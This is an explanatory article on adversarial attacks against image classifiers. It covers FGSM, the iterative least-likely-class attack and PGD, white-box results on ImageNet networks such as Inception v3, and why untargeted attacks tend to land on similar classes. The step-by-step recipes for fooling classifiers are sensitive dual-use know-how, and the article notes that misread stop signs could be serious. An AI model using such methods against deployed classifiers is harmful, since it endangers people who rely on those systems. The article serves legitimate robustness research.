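# Least-likely-class adversarial attacks and the meaning of the errors they cause

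## Image classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the classes of ImageNet

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs. An adversarial attack alters a picture so slightly that a person still sees the same thing, yet the classifier returns a wrong label. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adversarial attacks on simpler programs such as spam filters date back to at least 2004, and two research groups independently extended them to neural networks in 2013. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that classifiers make far more mistakes on adversarial pictures than on pictures with much stronger random noise.

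Some attackers accept any wrong label, while others choose one beforehand, such as the label to which the classifier gives the lowest probability. How much that choice matters depends on how the classifier assigns labels and which labels it can assign.

### From pixels to probabilities

To a computer, a colour picture is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually running from 0 to 255. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score per class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

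$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax gives each class a probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability. Because all the classes share one denominator, raising one class's probability lowers the others. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) uses this property to explain how training works.

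An imaginary network with three classes might give a photograph of a husky logits of 5 for "husky", 4 for "malamute" (a similar-looking sled dog) and −3 for "airliner". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.02%.

Training also needs a measure of error. The usual one is cross-entropy loss, which for a picture $X$ and a class $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that class:

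$$J(X, y) = -\log p(y \mid X)$$

The loss is close to zero when the class has nearly all the probability, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the loss in the example is 0.31 for "husky", 1.31 for "malamute" and 8.31 for "airliner". The losses differ by the same amounts as the logits, again because the classes share a denominator.

Another textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), works out the derivative of a class's loss with respect to each logit. The derivative is the class's probability minus 1 for its own logit, and the other class's probability for any other logit. The husky's loss therefore has a derivative of −0.27 with respect to the husky's logit, 0.27 with respect to the malamute's and 0.0002 with respect to the airliner's.

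### The gradient and the budget

During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the loss to find how each of the network's internal weights affects it, and the training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Continuing the same calculation back to the picture gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, written $\nabla_X J$, which measures, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little. An attacker uses this gradient to change the pixels while keeping the weights fixed.

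Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of why tiny changes are enough to fool a classifier. It starts with the simplest case, a score that is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. If the weights have an average size of $m$ and the attacker moves every value by $ε$ in the direction that raises the score, the score changes by $εmn$. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of values, even though no value moves by more than $ε$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even with an average weight of only 0.001, moving each value by one unit shifts the score by about 150.

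Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, resemble them closely enough for this explanation to hold, because designers favour near-linear components that are easy to train. They took the success of attacks built on that assumption as evidence for it. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review of the field, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) listed several other explanations and considered the question open.

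The ε in that argument is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value, but it doesn't limit how many pixels change. This way of measuring a perturbation is called the L∞ distance. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) also used the number of altered pixels (L0) and the straight-line distance between two pictures (L2), and conceded that none of the three perfectly captures what people notice. They worked with pixel values from 0 to 1, where a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale becomes 0.031. Papers use different scales, so it is worth checking the scale before comparing two budgets. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε to 16 or less in most of their experiments, because viewers perceive a change of that size as slight noise, if they perceive it at all.

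Clipping enforces the budget by moving any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. It also raises values below 0 to 0 and lowers values above 255 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 must end up between 92 and 108, and one that starts at 250 must end up between 242 and 255.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole budget at once:

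$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the true class, keeps only its sign at each pixel value, and moves every value by ε in that direction. If the loss were linear, no other change of at most ε per value would increase it more. In the best-known demonstration, the network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change no larger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

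The method needs only one gradient, so it takes very little compute, but it can fail because the loss can curve away from the gradient's linear approximation. A second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), reports that the method gives error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets between 2 and 32. The paper's standard network misclassified about 22% of unaltered pictures. Increasing the budget hardly raises the error rate until the noise is so strong that people can't recognize the picture either.

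The basic iterative method takes small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$X^{adv}_{0} = X, \qquad X^{adv}_{N+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X^{adv}_{N} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X^{adv}_{N}, y_{true})\big)\big\}$$

Here α is the step size. Kurakin and colleagues set it to 1, so each pixel value changes by one unit per step, and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. That makes 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16, enough to reach the edge of the permitted range without much computing. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each step, so the method can adjust to the curvature of the loss. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests on their standard network, error rates rose from 69% at a budget of 2 to 74% at a budget of 16. These rates are modestly higher than those from a single step.

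Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of this method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{S}$ is whatever set of perturbations the attacker may use, and Π is a projection, which moves any point outside the set to the nearest point inside it. When $\mathcal{S}$ contains every perturbation of at most ε per pixel value, the projection is simply clipping. But the recipe does not depend on that choice, as *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes, and an attacker can use it with L2 distance as well.

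PGD also commonly starts at a random point within the budget rather than at the original picture. *Torchattacks* (2020), a widely available library of attack code, offers this as an option. Mądry and colleagues used random starts to check whether the attack was missing perturbations that caused higher losses. They ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of a handful of small pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from a few examples and is not a proof, and they acknowledged that there might be isolated perturbations with much higher losses that gradient-based attacks would not find.

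### What the attacker aims for, and what the attacker can see

The formulas above all raise the loss of the true class without specifying which class should replace it. They describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, such as the least-likely-class attack, the attacker chooses one wrong class in advance and succeeds only if the classifier returns that class. The chosen class replaces the true class in the loss, and a minus sign replaces the plus, so that each step lowers the loss of the chosen class.

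Every successful targeted attack also counts as a successful untargeted one, but not vice versa. Carlini and Wagner therefore called untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" and left them out of their experiments. They described an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack towards each wrong class and keeping the result that needed the smallest change. This suggests that the wrong label in an untargeted attack is seldom arbitrary.

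Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case, and because computing the gradient in the formulas above requires the network's weights. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit images and see the system's outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

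A black-box attacker can estimate a gradient from many queries if the model returns probabilities or logits. If it returns only the final label, the attacker has to find the boundary between classes by trial and error, and cannot directly read off which class is the least likely. In either case, the attacker can instead train a substitute network, attack it with full access, and hope that the altered picture also fools the original target, an effect researchers call transfer.

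### The thousand classes of ImageNet

Most of the evidence on least-likely-class attacks comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its categories come from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms into "synsets" and arranges these in a hierarchy from general to specific. By August 2014, the full collection held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 synsets (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). In papers on adversarial attacks, "ImageNet" nearly always means a smaller version that the organisers of an annual competition made from 1,000 of the synsets. It has 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures. The organisers never released the test labels for the current version, so researchers generally test on the validation pictures, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*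 (2026) still does.

The organisers chose the 1,000 synsets so that none is an ancestor of another, which means "dog" cannot be a class alongside "Siberian husky". Two closely related breeds can still be separate classes, however, and look almost the same. The rule also did not prevent every overlap. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) reports incorrect labels and classes with overlapping or ambiguous definitions. Some confusions between similar classes may therefore be due to the labels as much as to the classifier.

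For the 2012 competition, the organisers replaced 90 synsets with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list has stayed the same since. An older benchmark, PASCAL VOC, had a single class for all dogs. Other parts of the ImageNet list are much less detailed. Only three classes (groom, baseball player and scuba diver) belong to the "person" branch of WordNet, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) observes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) counted 410 classes of living things, including 59 birds, 20 primates, 13 felines and 130 canines.

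More than a tenth of the classes are dogs, but published counts differ. Russakovsky and colleagues give 120 breeds. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) worked with 117 in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, and *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) uses classes 151 to 268, a total of 118. The larger figure of 130 comes from a wider group. ImageNet also has classes for the timber wolf, white wolf, red wolf, coyote and dingo, which are canines but not dog breeds, as Kisel and colleagues show on the page for their audit of the dataset. The difference is harmless for most purposes, but a rate of "dog-for-dog" errors from one study is not strictly comparable with a rate of "canine-for-canine" errors from another.

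CIFAR-10, another common test set, has small pictures and only ten classes, including cat, dog, deer, bird, plane, car and truck. Kurakin and colleagues described its classes as "highly distinct from each other", which is broadly right but a little generous, since *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) reports that attacks tend to be easier between certain pairs, such as cat and dog or bird and plane. Even so, CIFAR-10 has no separate classes for dog breeds, so any successful attack on a picture of a dog has to get it labelled as a different kind of thing. On a count of 117 dog breeds in ImageNet, 116 of the 999 wrong classes for a husky are other breeds. A wrong label chosen at random would therefore be another dog about one time in nine, but an untargeted attack does not choose at random.

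People also confuse similar breeds of dog, and *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), which describes an entry to the 2012 competition, remarks that telling breeds of husky apart is often hard without expert knowledge. Kurakin and colleagues called the confusion of one sled dog with another an uninteresting error, and devised the least-likely-class attack to produce more interesting ones. Attacks are usually measured by the fooling rate, the share of pictures whose predicted class changes, which counts a husky labelled as a malamute the same as a husky labelled as an airliner. Mopuri and colleagues accepted that there is a case for this, since a robust classifier should not change its label at all under a perturbation that people can barely see. But they objected that some errors do more harm in use than others, and that mixing up two breeds may do little harm while misreading a stop sign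 could be serious. Ozbulak and colleagues went further and asked whether an error between very similar classes should count as a successful attack at all.

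## How the least-likely-class attack works

Targeted attacks on neural networks go back to 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a picture $x$, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ return that label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

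The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The first is hard to optimise directly because a picture either meets it or doesn't, so there is no gradual improvement for an optimisation program to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty and minimised $c|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r, l)$. The loss falls as the network gives $l$ more probability, and the constant $c$ sets the weight on the size of the change. They solved this with a standard optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS, trying different values of $c$.

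The best-known demonstration in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" always used "ostrich" as the target. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, gave that label to every altered picture shown, and the pictures were chosen at random. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 on the 0–255 scale.

The method is slow because each picture needs several rounds of optimisation. It also minimises the distance without capping it, so the result may exceed a given limit, as Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) point out in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. Using a fixed target also makes the errors vary in severity, since labelling a lorry "ostrich" is a severe error, but giving another large bird that label is a fairly mild one.

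### Choosing the target

Kurakin and colleagues wanted a cheap attack with a fixed budget that would also avoid dull errors such as one sled dog for another. They let the network pick the target, separately for each picture:

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_{y} \, p(y \mid X)$$

The attack targets the least-likely class, the one to which the network gives the lowest probability on the unaltered picture. "Adversarial examples in the physical world" argues that in a well-trained classifier this class is usually very unlike the true one, so the network might mistake a dog for an airplane. Finding the class takes one run of the network and requires no word hierarchy, human judgement or knowledge of the true label.

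The target class is very likely to be unrelated to the picture, but it isn't the most unrelated class in any exact sense. The choice of target depends on the network's ranking, and two networks may rank different classes last. Most of the 999 wrong classes receive almost no probability, so small differences between logits presumably decide which one comes last.

### The procedure

The iterative version runs as follows:

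1. Run the network on the unaltered picture and note $y_{LL}$. This target stays fixed, even if another class later drops below it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for $y_{LL}$ with respect to the pixels.
3. Subtract α times the sign of that gradient from each pixel value.
4. Clip the result to the budget and to the 0–255 scale.
5. Return to step 2 with the altered picture, until the chosen number of steps is complete.

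In symbols:

$$X^{adv}_{0} = X, \qquad X^{adv}_{N+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X^{adv}_{N} - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X^{adv}_{N}, y_{LL})\big)\big\}$$

The least-likely-class attack is the targeted form of the basic iterative method. Wiyatno and colleagues explain how it differs from an untargeted attack by comparing both to training. An untargeted attack undoes training by raising the loss that training had lowered, while the least-likely-class attack lowers the loss on an image paired with a false label, such as a picture of a husky labelled "airliner". This resembles a short training run on a mislabelled example, except that the attack changes the pixels instead of the weights.

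In the imaginary three-class network with logits of 5 for "husky", 4 for "malamute" and −3 for "airliner", the target is "airliner". The loss for that target has a derivative of −0.9998 with respect to the airliner's logit, 0.73 with respect to the husky's and 0.27 with respect to the malamute's. The attack therefore lowers the loss by raising the airliner's logit and lowering both dogs' logits. The network predicts "airliner" once its logit is the highest of the three.

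Kurakin and colleagues used the same settings as for the basic method: α = 1, with the number of steps set to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. A budget of ε = 4 therefore gives five steps. The table uses made-up gradients to follow one pixel value that starts at 253. The budget would allow values from 249 to 257, but pixel values cannot exceed 255.

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value after the move | Value after clipping |
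|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | 254 | 254 |
| 2 | − | 255 | 255 |
| 3 | − | 256 | 255 |
| 4 | + | 254 | 254 |
| 5 | − | 255 | 255 |

A negative gradient means that raising the pixel value would lower the target's loss, so the attack raises it. At step 4, the other pixels have changed enough to reverse the gradient's sign, so the attack lowers the value. The size of the gradient doesn't affect the size of the change. If a pixel value started at 100 and its gradient were negative at every step, it would reach 104 at the fourth step, and clipping would cancel the fifth increase.

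At ε = 4, the formula for the number of steps gives one more step than a pixel needs to reach the edge of its range, and at ε = 16 it gives four more. Many pixels never reach that edge because their gradients change sign along the way. Kurakin and colleagues noted that the iterative attacks do not always end on the edge of the budget, and that their perturbations look finer than those of the single-step method.

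### The one-step and random-target versions

The same idea works with a single gradient, as Kurakin and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*:

$$X^{adv} = X - \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{target})\big)$$

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" calls the one-step targeted attack "step l.l." when the target is the least-likely class and "step rnd." when the target is a random class. Random targets are more varied, but they may be close to the true class, such as another breed when the image shows a dog. An attacker can also use a random target in the iterative procedure by substituting it for $y_{LL}$.

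The name "step l.l." describes the direction of the step, not necessarily the class the network assigns to the resulting picture. Carlini and Wagner ran single-step and iterative attacks on 1,000 pictures that Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet network, had classified correctly. They raised the limit on pixel changes as far as necessary and counted an attack as successful only if the network predicted the chosen class. The single-step attack succeeded for 2% of the pictures when the target was random and for none when it was the least-likely class. The iterative attack succeeded for 99% and 98%, respectively.

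Dong and colleagues found the same gap when they attacked six networks at once with a budget of 48. The single-step attack hit its target at most 0.5% of the time, while the iterative attack did so at least 99.6% of the time. So when a step-l.l. image fools a network, the network nearly always assigns it a class that is neither the true one nor the target.

The reason is the curvature of the loss, which a single gradient cannot follow. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that on a standard Inception v3, the loss of the true class after a step-l.l. attack was about 19% of what an iterative attack reached. (They write that the single step gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but they treat a fall to 7% on another network as a deterioration, so the figure must be a share of the optimum.) The perturbations from single-step and iterative attacks also had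 an average cosine similarity of only 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation.

A single step is often enough, though, to make a model give a wrong answer. In Tramèr and colleagues' test on 10,000 pictures with a budget of about 16, step l.l. produced error rates of 69.6% on Inception v3, 60.2% on the newer Inception v4 and 50.7% on Inception ResNet v2. The attack takes little compute and doesn't need the true label, which later made it attractive for adversarial training.

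### The white-box results of 2016

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports the accuracy of a normally trained Inception v3 when the attacker had full access to the network. On unaltered pictures, the network's first choice was correct about 78% of the time (top-1 accuracy), and the true class was among its five most probable about 94% of the time (top-5 accuracy).

| Attack | Accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
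|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative least-likely | top-1 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| | top-5 | 49.3% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Basic iterative (untargeted) | top-1 | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| | top-5 | 43.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| Step l.l. | top-1 | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| | top-5 | 60.0% | 55.6% | 55.1% | 57.2% |

These figures count any wrong answer as an error, so a picture of a husky aimed at "airliner" counts even if the network labels it "snowplough". An accuracy of 0.7% therefore does not mean that the other 99.3% of the pictures reached their target. Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that many would have. Their version of the iterative attack needed an average change of 0.03 on the 0–1 scale to reach the least-likely class. That is about 8 on the 0–255 scale, or half the largest change allowed in the table. But they set no upper limit on the change,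 so their 98% success rate does not apply directly here.

Surprisingly, the least-likely-class attack left only 0.7% of the answers correct in the table, while the basic iterative attack left 25.9%, even though its goal was easier because any wrong class counted as a success. Kurakin and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked four networks, two of them Inception v3 models with different random starting weights, on 1,000 pictures at the same budget. The basic iterative attack gave error rates of 73% to 79%, and the least-likely version gave 99% or 100%.

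The basic attack should succeed at least as often as the least-likely-class attack, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The least-likely-class attack fooled the network on nearly every picture, so a suitable perturbation existed within the budget for at least 97% of the pictures on which the basic attack failed. The basic attack did not find these perturbations, so the difference comes from its search rather than from the network's robustness.

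Under the basic attack at ε = 16, the true class stayed in first place for 25.9% of the pictures and in the top five for 28.8%, so it fell to between second and fifth place for only about 3%. Under step l.l. the same share is nearly 28%. The basic attack seems to have pushed the true class out of the top five for most pictures and to have had almost no effect on the rest. A larger budget hardly helped with the rest, as accuracy fell by less than six points between ε = 2 and ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues also found, on all 50,000 validation pictures, that the basic method stopped improving at larger budgets. This reading is an inference, but the figures fit an attack that made little progress on some pictures from the start better than one that was limited by its budget.

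### Were there too few steps?

The least-likely-class attack used the same number of steps as the basic attack, each of the same size, and had to move the image to a more distant class. So although twenty steps is few by later standards, stopping too early probably doesn't explain the basic attack's weaker results.

Later evidence counts more strongly against this explanation. Dong and colleagues ran the untargeted iterative attack on Inception v3 with a budget of 16 and only 10 steps, using 1,000 pictures that the network had classified correctly. The attack fooled the network on all of them. The success rate was 99.9% on Inception v4, 99.6% on Inception ResNet v2 and 98.6% on a 152-layer ResNet. In another experiment, they set the step size to 1, as in 2016, and let the number of steps grow with the budget. The success rate on Inception v3 again soon reached 100%.

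The 2016 accuracy figures include pictures that the network got wrong before any attack, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. If those pictures stayed wrong under attack, excluding them widens the gap, because the basic method then fooled the network on about 67% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, compared with 100% for Dong and colleagues.

### Was it label smoothing?

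Standard training for Inception v3 includes label smoothing, which replaces the usual target probabilities of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest with slightly less certain ones. With a smoothing factor $s$ and $K$ classes, the target is $s/K$ for each wrong class and the remainder for the true class. A common choice is $s = 0.1$, which on ImageNet gives targets of about 0.9 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others.

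Label smoothing can make a network seem robust to an untargeted attack when it is not. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing factor of 0.9, so the training labels assigned a probability of 0.19 to the true class and 0.09 to each wrong one. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8, the network kept an accuracy of about 75%, while a similar network without smoothing fell to zero. An attack that restarted repeatedly and aimed at a different class each time cut the smoothed network's accuracy to 25%, and one that began from more varied starting points cut it to 0.15%.

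As in 2016, an untargeted search stalls, and giving it a target helps it progress. Fu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary attack follows a locally wrong direction and cannot escape it. This would also explain why smaller steps sometimes worked less well than larger ones. On their smoothed network, accuracy was 64% after 10 steps of PGD and 75% after 20 smaller steps.

Yet the explanation fits Inception v3 poorly. Label smoothing's protective effect became marked only at smoothing factors above 0.3, well beyond normal practice. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that smoothing kept PGD from working properly when training also included single-step adversarial images and large random noise, but that PGD worked as expected, with or without smoothing, when the adversarial images came from a multi-step attack. The Inception v3 in the 2016 table had no adversarial training at all. If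 Dong and colleagues trained their Inception v3 with the standard recipe, as seems likely, it had label smoothing too, and the untargeted attack still succeeded every time.

### Did the untargeted gradient shrink?

The remaining candidate explanation is the loss function. The derivative of the true class's loss with respect to its own logit is the class's probability minus 1, so it approaches zero as the network becomes more confident in that class. At a probability of 99.99%, it is only −0.0001. The least-likely class starts with a probability near zero, so its derivative is near −1. An untargeted attack therefore starts with its weakest signal on the pictures the network classifies most confidently, while a least-likely-class attack starts with its strongest. That would fit the split in the top-5 figures.

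But the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, and a tiny negative number has the same sign as a large one. Shrinking the gradient harms the attack only when the computer rounds it to zero or when rounding errors are larger than the gradient itself. The sign is then zero or meaningless, and the attack fails to move the picture toward the target class, however large the budget.

Carlini and Wagner examined defensive distillation, a training method that made a network's logits nearly a hundred times larger, and found that the gradients became zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Several earlier attacks failed for that reason. However, the fast gradient sign method still failed after they scaled the logits back down, and they could not explain why.

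*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on ballots, reports a more recent case. Its iterative attacks with cross-entropy loss failed against a small network, ResNet-20, even with a budget of 255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other. One attack left accuracy at 16% when it should have reduced it to zero. The study attributes this to gradient masking, a general term for gradients that don't lead an attacker to perturbations that exist.

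One way to test the idea is to use a loss that cannot shrink. The margin loss subtracts the true class's logit from the highest logit among the wrong classes:

$$L = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin loss has a derivative of −1 for the true class and 1 for the strongest rival, however confident the network is, so switching to it should help if the problem is a vanishing gradient. For targeted attacks, Carlini and Wagner found that a similar loss on the logits worked better than cross-entropy. An attack built on it reached the least-likely class on Inception v3 every time, with an average change of 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the iterative sign method, though the two attacks also differed in other ways. On Fu and colleagues' heavily smoothed network, accuracy was 74.1% with the margin loss and 74.8% without it, so a shrinking gradient was evidently not what protected that network.

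Label smoothing and vanishing gradients are also hard to reconcile as explanations for 2016, because smoothing discourages the extreme confidence that makes the gradient vanish. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds up to 1 only when it is within a few hundred-millionths of 1, and a network trained toward a target of about 0.9 should seldom produce a probability that high.

### What remains of the puzzle

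The single-step results suggest that the number of steps is not the only cause of the shortfall. At ε = 16, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, gave one of Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 networks an error rate of 65%. It fooled the network on roughly 55% of the images the network had originally classified correctly. Dong and colleagues report 72.3% for the same method, architecture and budget.

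The untargeted attacks of 2016 were therefore weaker than later ones, with a single step and with many. The weakness appeared on all four networks in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and on the pre-trained Inception v3 of the earlier paper, where the basic iterative attack at ε = 16 left 28.4% of 102 randomly chosen pictures correctly labelled and the least-likely attack left 1.0%. The most plausible explanation, though still a guess, is that something the experiments shared, perhaps the way the code computed the loss, spoiled the untargeted gradient on some of the pictures. Attacking the original networks with the margin loss, or checking how many of the gradients were exactly zero, would test this.

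The 25.9% figure is thus a poor guide to the strength of untargeted attacks in general. Carlini and Wagner measured larger changes for harder goals, as one would expect. With the iterative sign method, the average change was 0.004 when any wrong class would do, 0.01 for a random target and 0.03 for the least-likely class, or roughly 1, 3 and 8 units on the 0–255 scale.

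## Why untargeted attacks reach similar classes first

The loss in an untargeted attack is defined using only the true class, but its gradient points mainly towards the wrong classes that already have the most probability. For a photograph of a husky, these tend to be other dogs.

### Two gradients

The pixels affect the loss only through the logits. The chain rule therefore gives the gradient in two parts: how the loss responds to each logit, and how that logit responds to the pixels, written $\nabla z_j$. The first part is the class's probability, minus 1 in the case of the true class. Multiplying and adding gives

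$$\nabla_X J(X, y_{true}) = (p_{true} - 1)\nabla z_{true} + \sum_{j \neq true} p_j \nabla z_j$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so $1 - p_{true}$ equals the combined probability of the wrong classes. Dividing the first term among them gives

$$\nabla_X J(X, y_{true}) = \sum_{j \neq true} p_j\,(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_{true})$$

Each bracket is the direction that most quickly raises one rival class's logit relative to the true class's. The untargeted attack adds up these directions, weighting each by the rival's current probability.

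For a targeted attack, which follows the negative gradient of the loss for its target $t$, the same steps give

$$-\nabla_X J(X, t) = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j\,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_j)$$

Here the target's gradient appears in every term. The weights add up to $1 - p_t$, which is almost exactly 1 for the least-likely class, so the attack moves toward the target from the first step, however improbable the target is. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024), a paper on finding which pixels drive a network's decision, combines targeted and untargeted attacks because an untargeted attack alone may miss what the network has learned about other classes.

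It helps to separate the size of the untargeted gradient from its direction. Let $q_j$ be rival $j$'s share of the probability that the true class does not have:

$$\nabla_X J(X, y_{true}) = (1 - p_{true}) \sum_{j \neq true} q_j\,(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_{true}), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_{true}}$$

The factor in front shrinks as the network's confidence increases, which is the vanishing gradient discussed earlier. The shares depend only on the differences between the wrong classes' logits. If the malamute's logit is 10 above the airliner's, the malamute has about 22,000 times the airliner's weight.

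Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the predicted label, but it changes the gradient's size and direction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, and found that dividing its logits by a constant made PGD effective again. Division also evens out the rival classes' shares of the gradient weight. If two rivals' logits differ by 10, dividing by 10 reduces the ratio of their shares to only 2.7 to 1. Larger logits concentrate the weight on a single rival. In the limit, the weights form what *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) calls a "label-flip" vector, which raises one logit and lowers another.

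Each rival's share of the gradient changes as the attack proceeds. If a step raises the malamute's logit more than the other rivals', the malamute's share of the next gradient also grows, so an early lead tends to widen. Another class can still overtake it, because the loss doesn't commit the attack to one class. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) calls this "class drift" and points out that the margin loss avoids it by always comparing the true class with its nearest competitor.

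### The distance to a rival class

The gradient gives a direction but doesn't say how far the attacker has to go. A linear classifier, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, allows an exact answer. The label changes from the true class to a rival $k$ where their two logits are equal, so the attacker has to close the gap $z_{true} - z_k$. The quickest way is to move along $w_k - w_{true}$, the difference between the two classes' weights. Each unit of L2 distance in that direction closes the gap by the length of that difference, so the distance to the boundary is

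$$d_k = \frac{z_{true} - z_k}{\|w_{true} - w_k\|_2}$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack based on this formula. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proved the formula again and described the numerator as a distance and the denominator as a speed.

Similarity between classes affects both the logit gap and how quickly a perturbation closes it. A class that resembles the true one usually has a logit only slightly lower, but its weights are also similar, so the gap closes slowly. The similar class is nearest only if its gap is small enough to make up for the slower closing.

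It does, by a wide margin, in the following example. The classifier has three classes and no constant terms, and the input is (3, 0.5, 0).

| Class | Weights | Score | Gap to husky | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | (2, 1, 0) | 6.5 | – | – | – |
| Malamute | (2, −1, 0) | 5.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Airliner | (−2, 0, 1) | −6 | 12.5 | 4.24 | 2.95 |

The airliner's gap is 12.5 times as wide as the malamute's but closes more than twice as fast, so the airliner is almost six times as far away.

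Softmax gives the husky 73%, the malamute 27% and the airliner about 0.0003%. The untargeted gradient is therefore about (−0.00001, −0.54, 0.000003). A step in this direction lowers the second value, the only one on which the two dogs' weights differ. A targeted attack on "airliner" follows (−4, −0.46, 1), which mostly lowers the first value.

### Why a target has to beat every class

The 2.95 in the table is the distance to the nearest point where the airliner and husky scores are equal. At that point, (0.22, −0.19, 0.69), both classes score 0.25, but the malamute scores 0.64, so the classifier labels the input "malamute".

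Moving toward that point lowers both values, and once the second is negative, the malamute scores higher than the husky. In this direction, the classifier outputs "malamute" for changes between 2.12 and 3.05 in length, and "airliner" only for longer ones. If the limit on the size of the change falls between those lengths, the targeted attack fails and the husky is labelled as a malamute, another sled dog.

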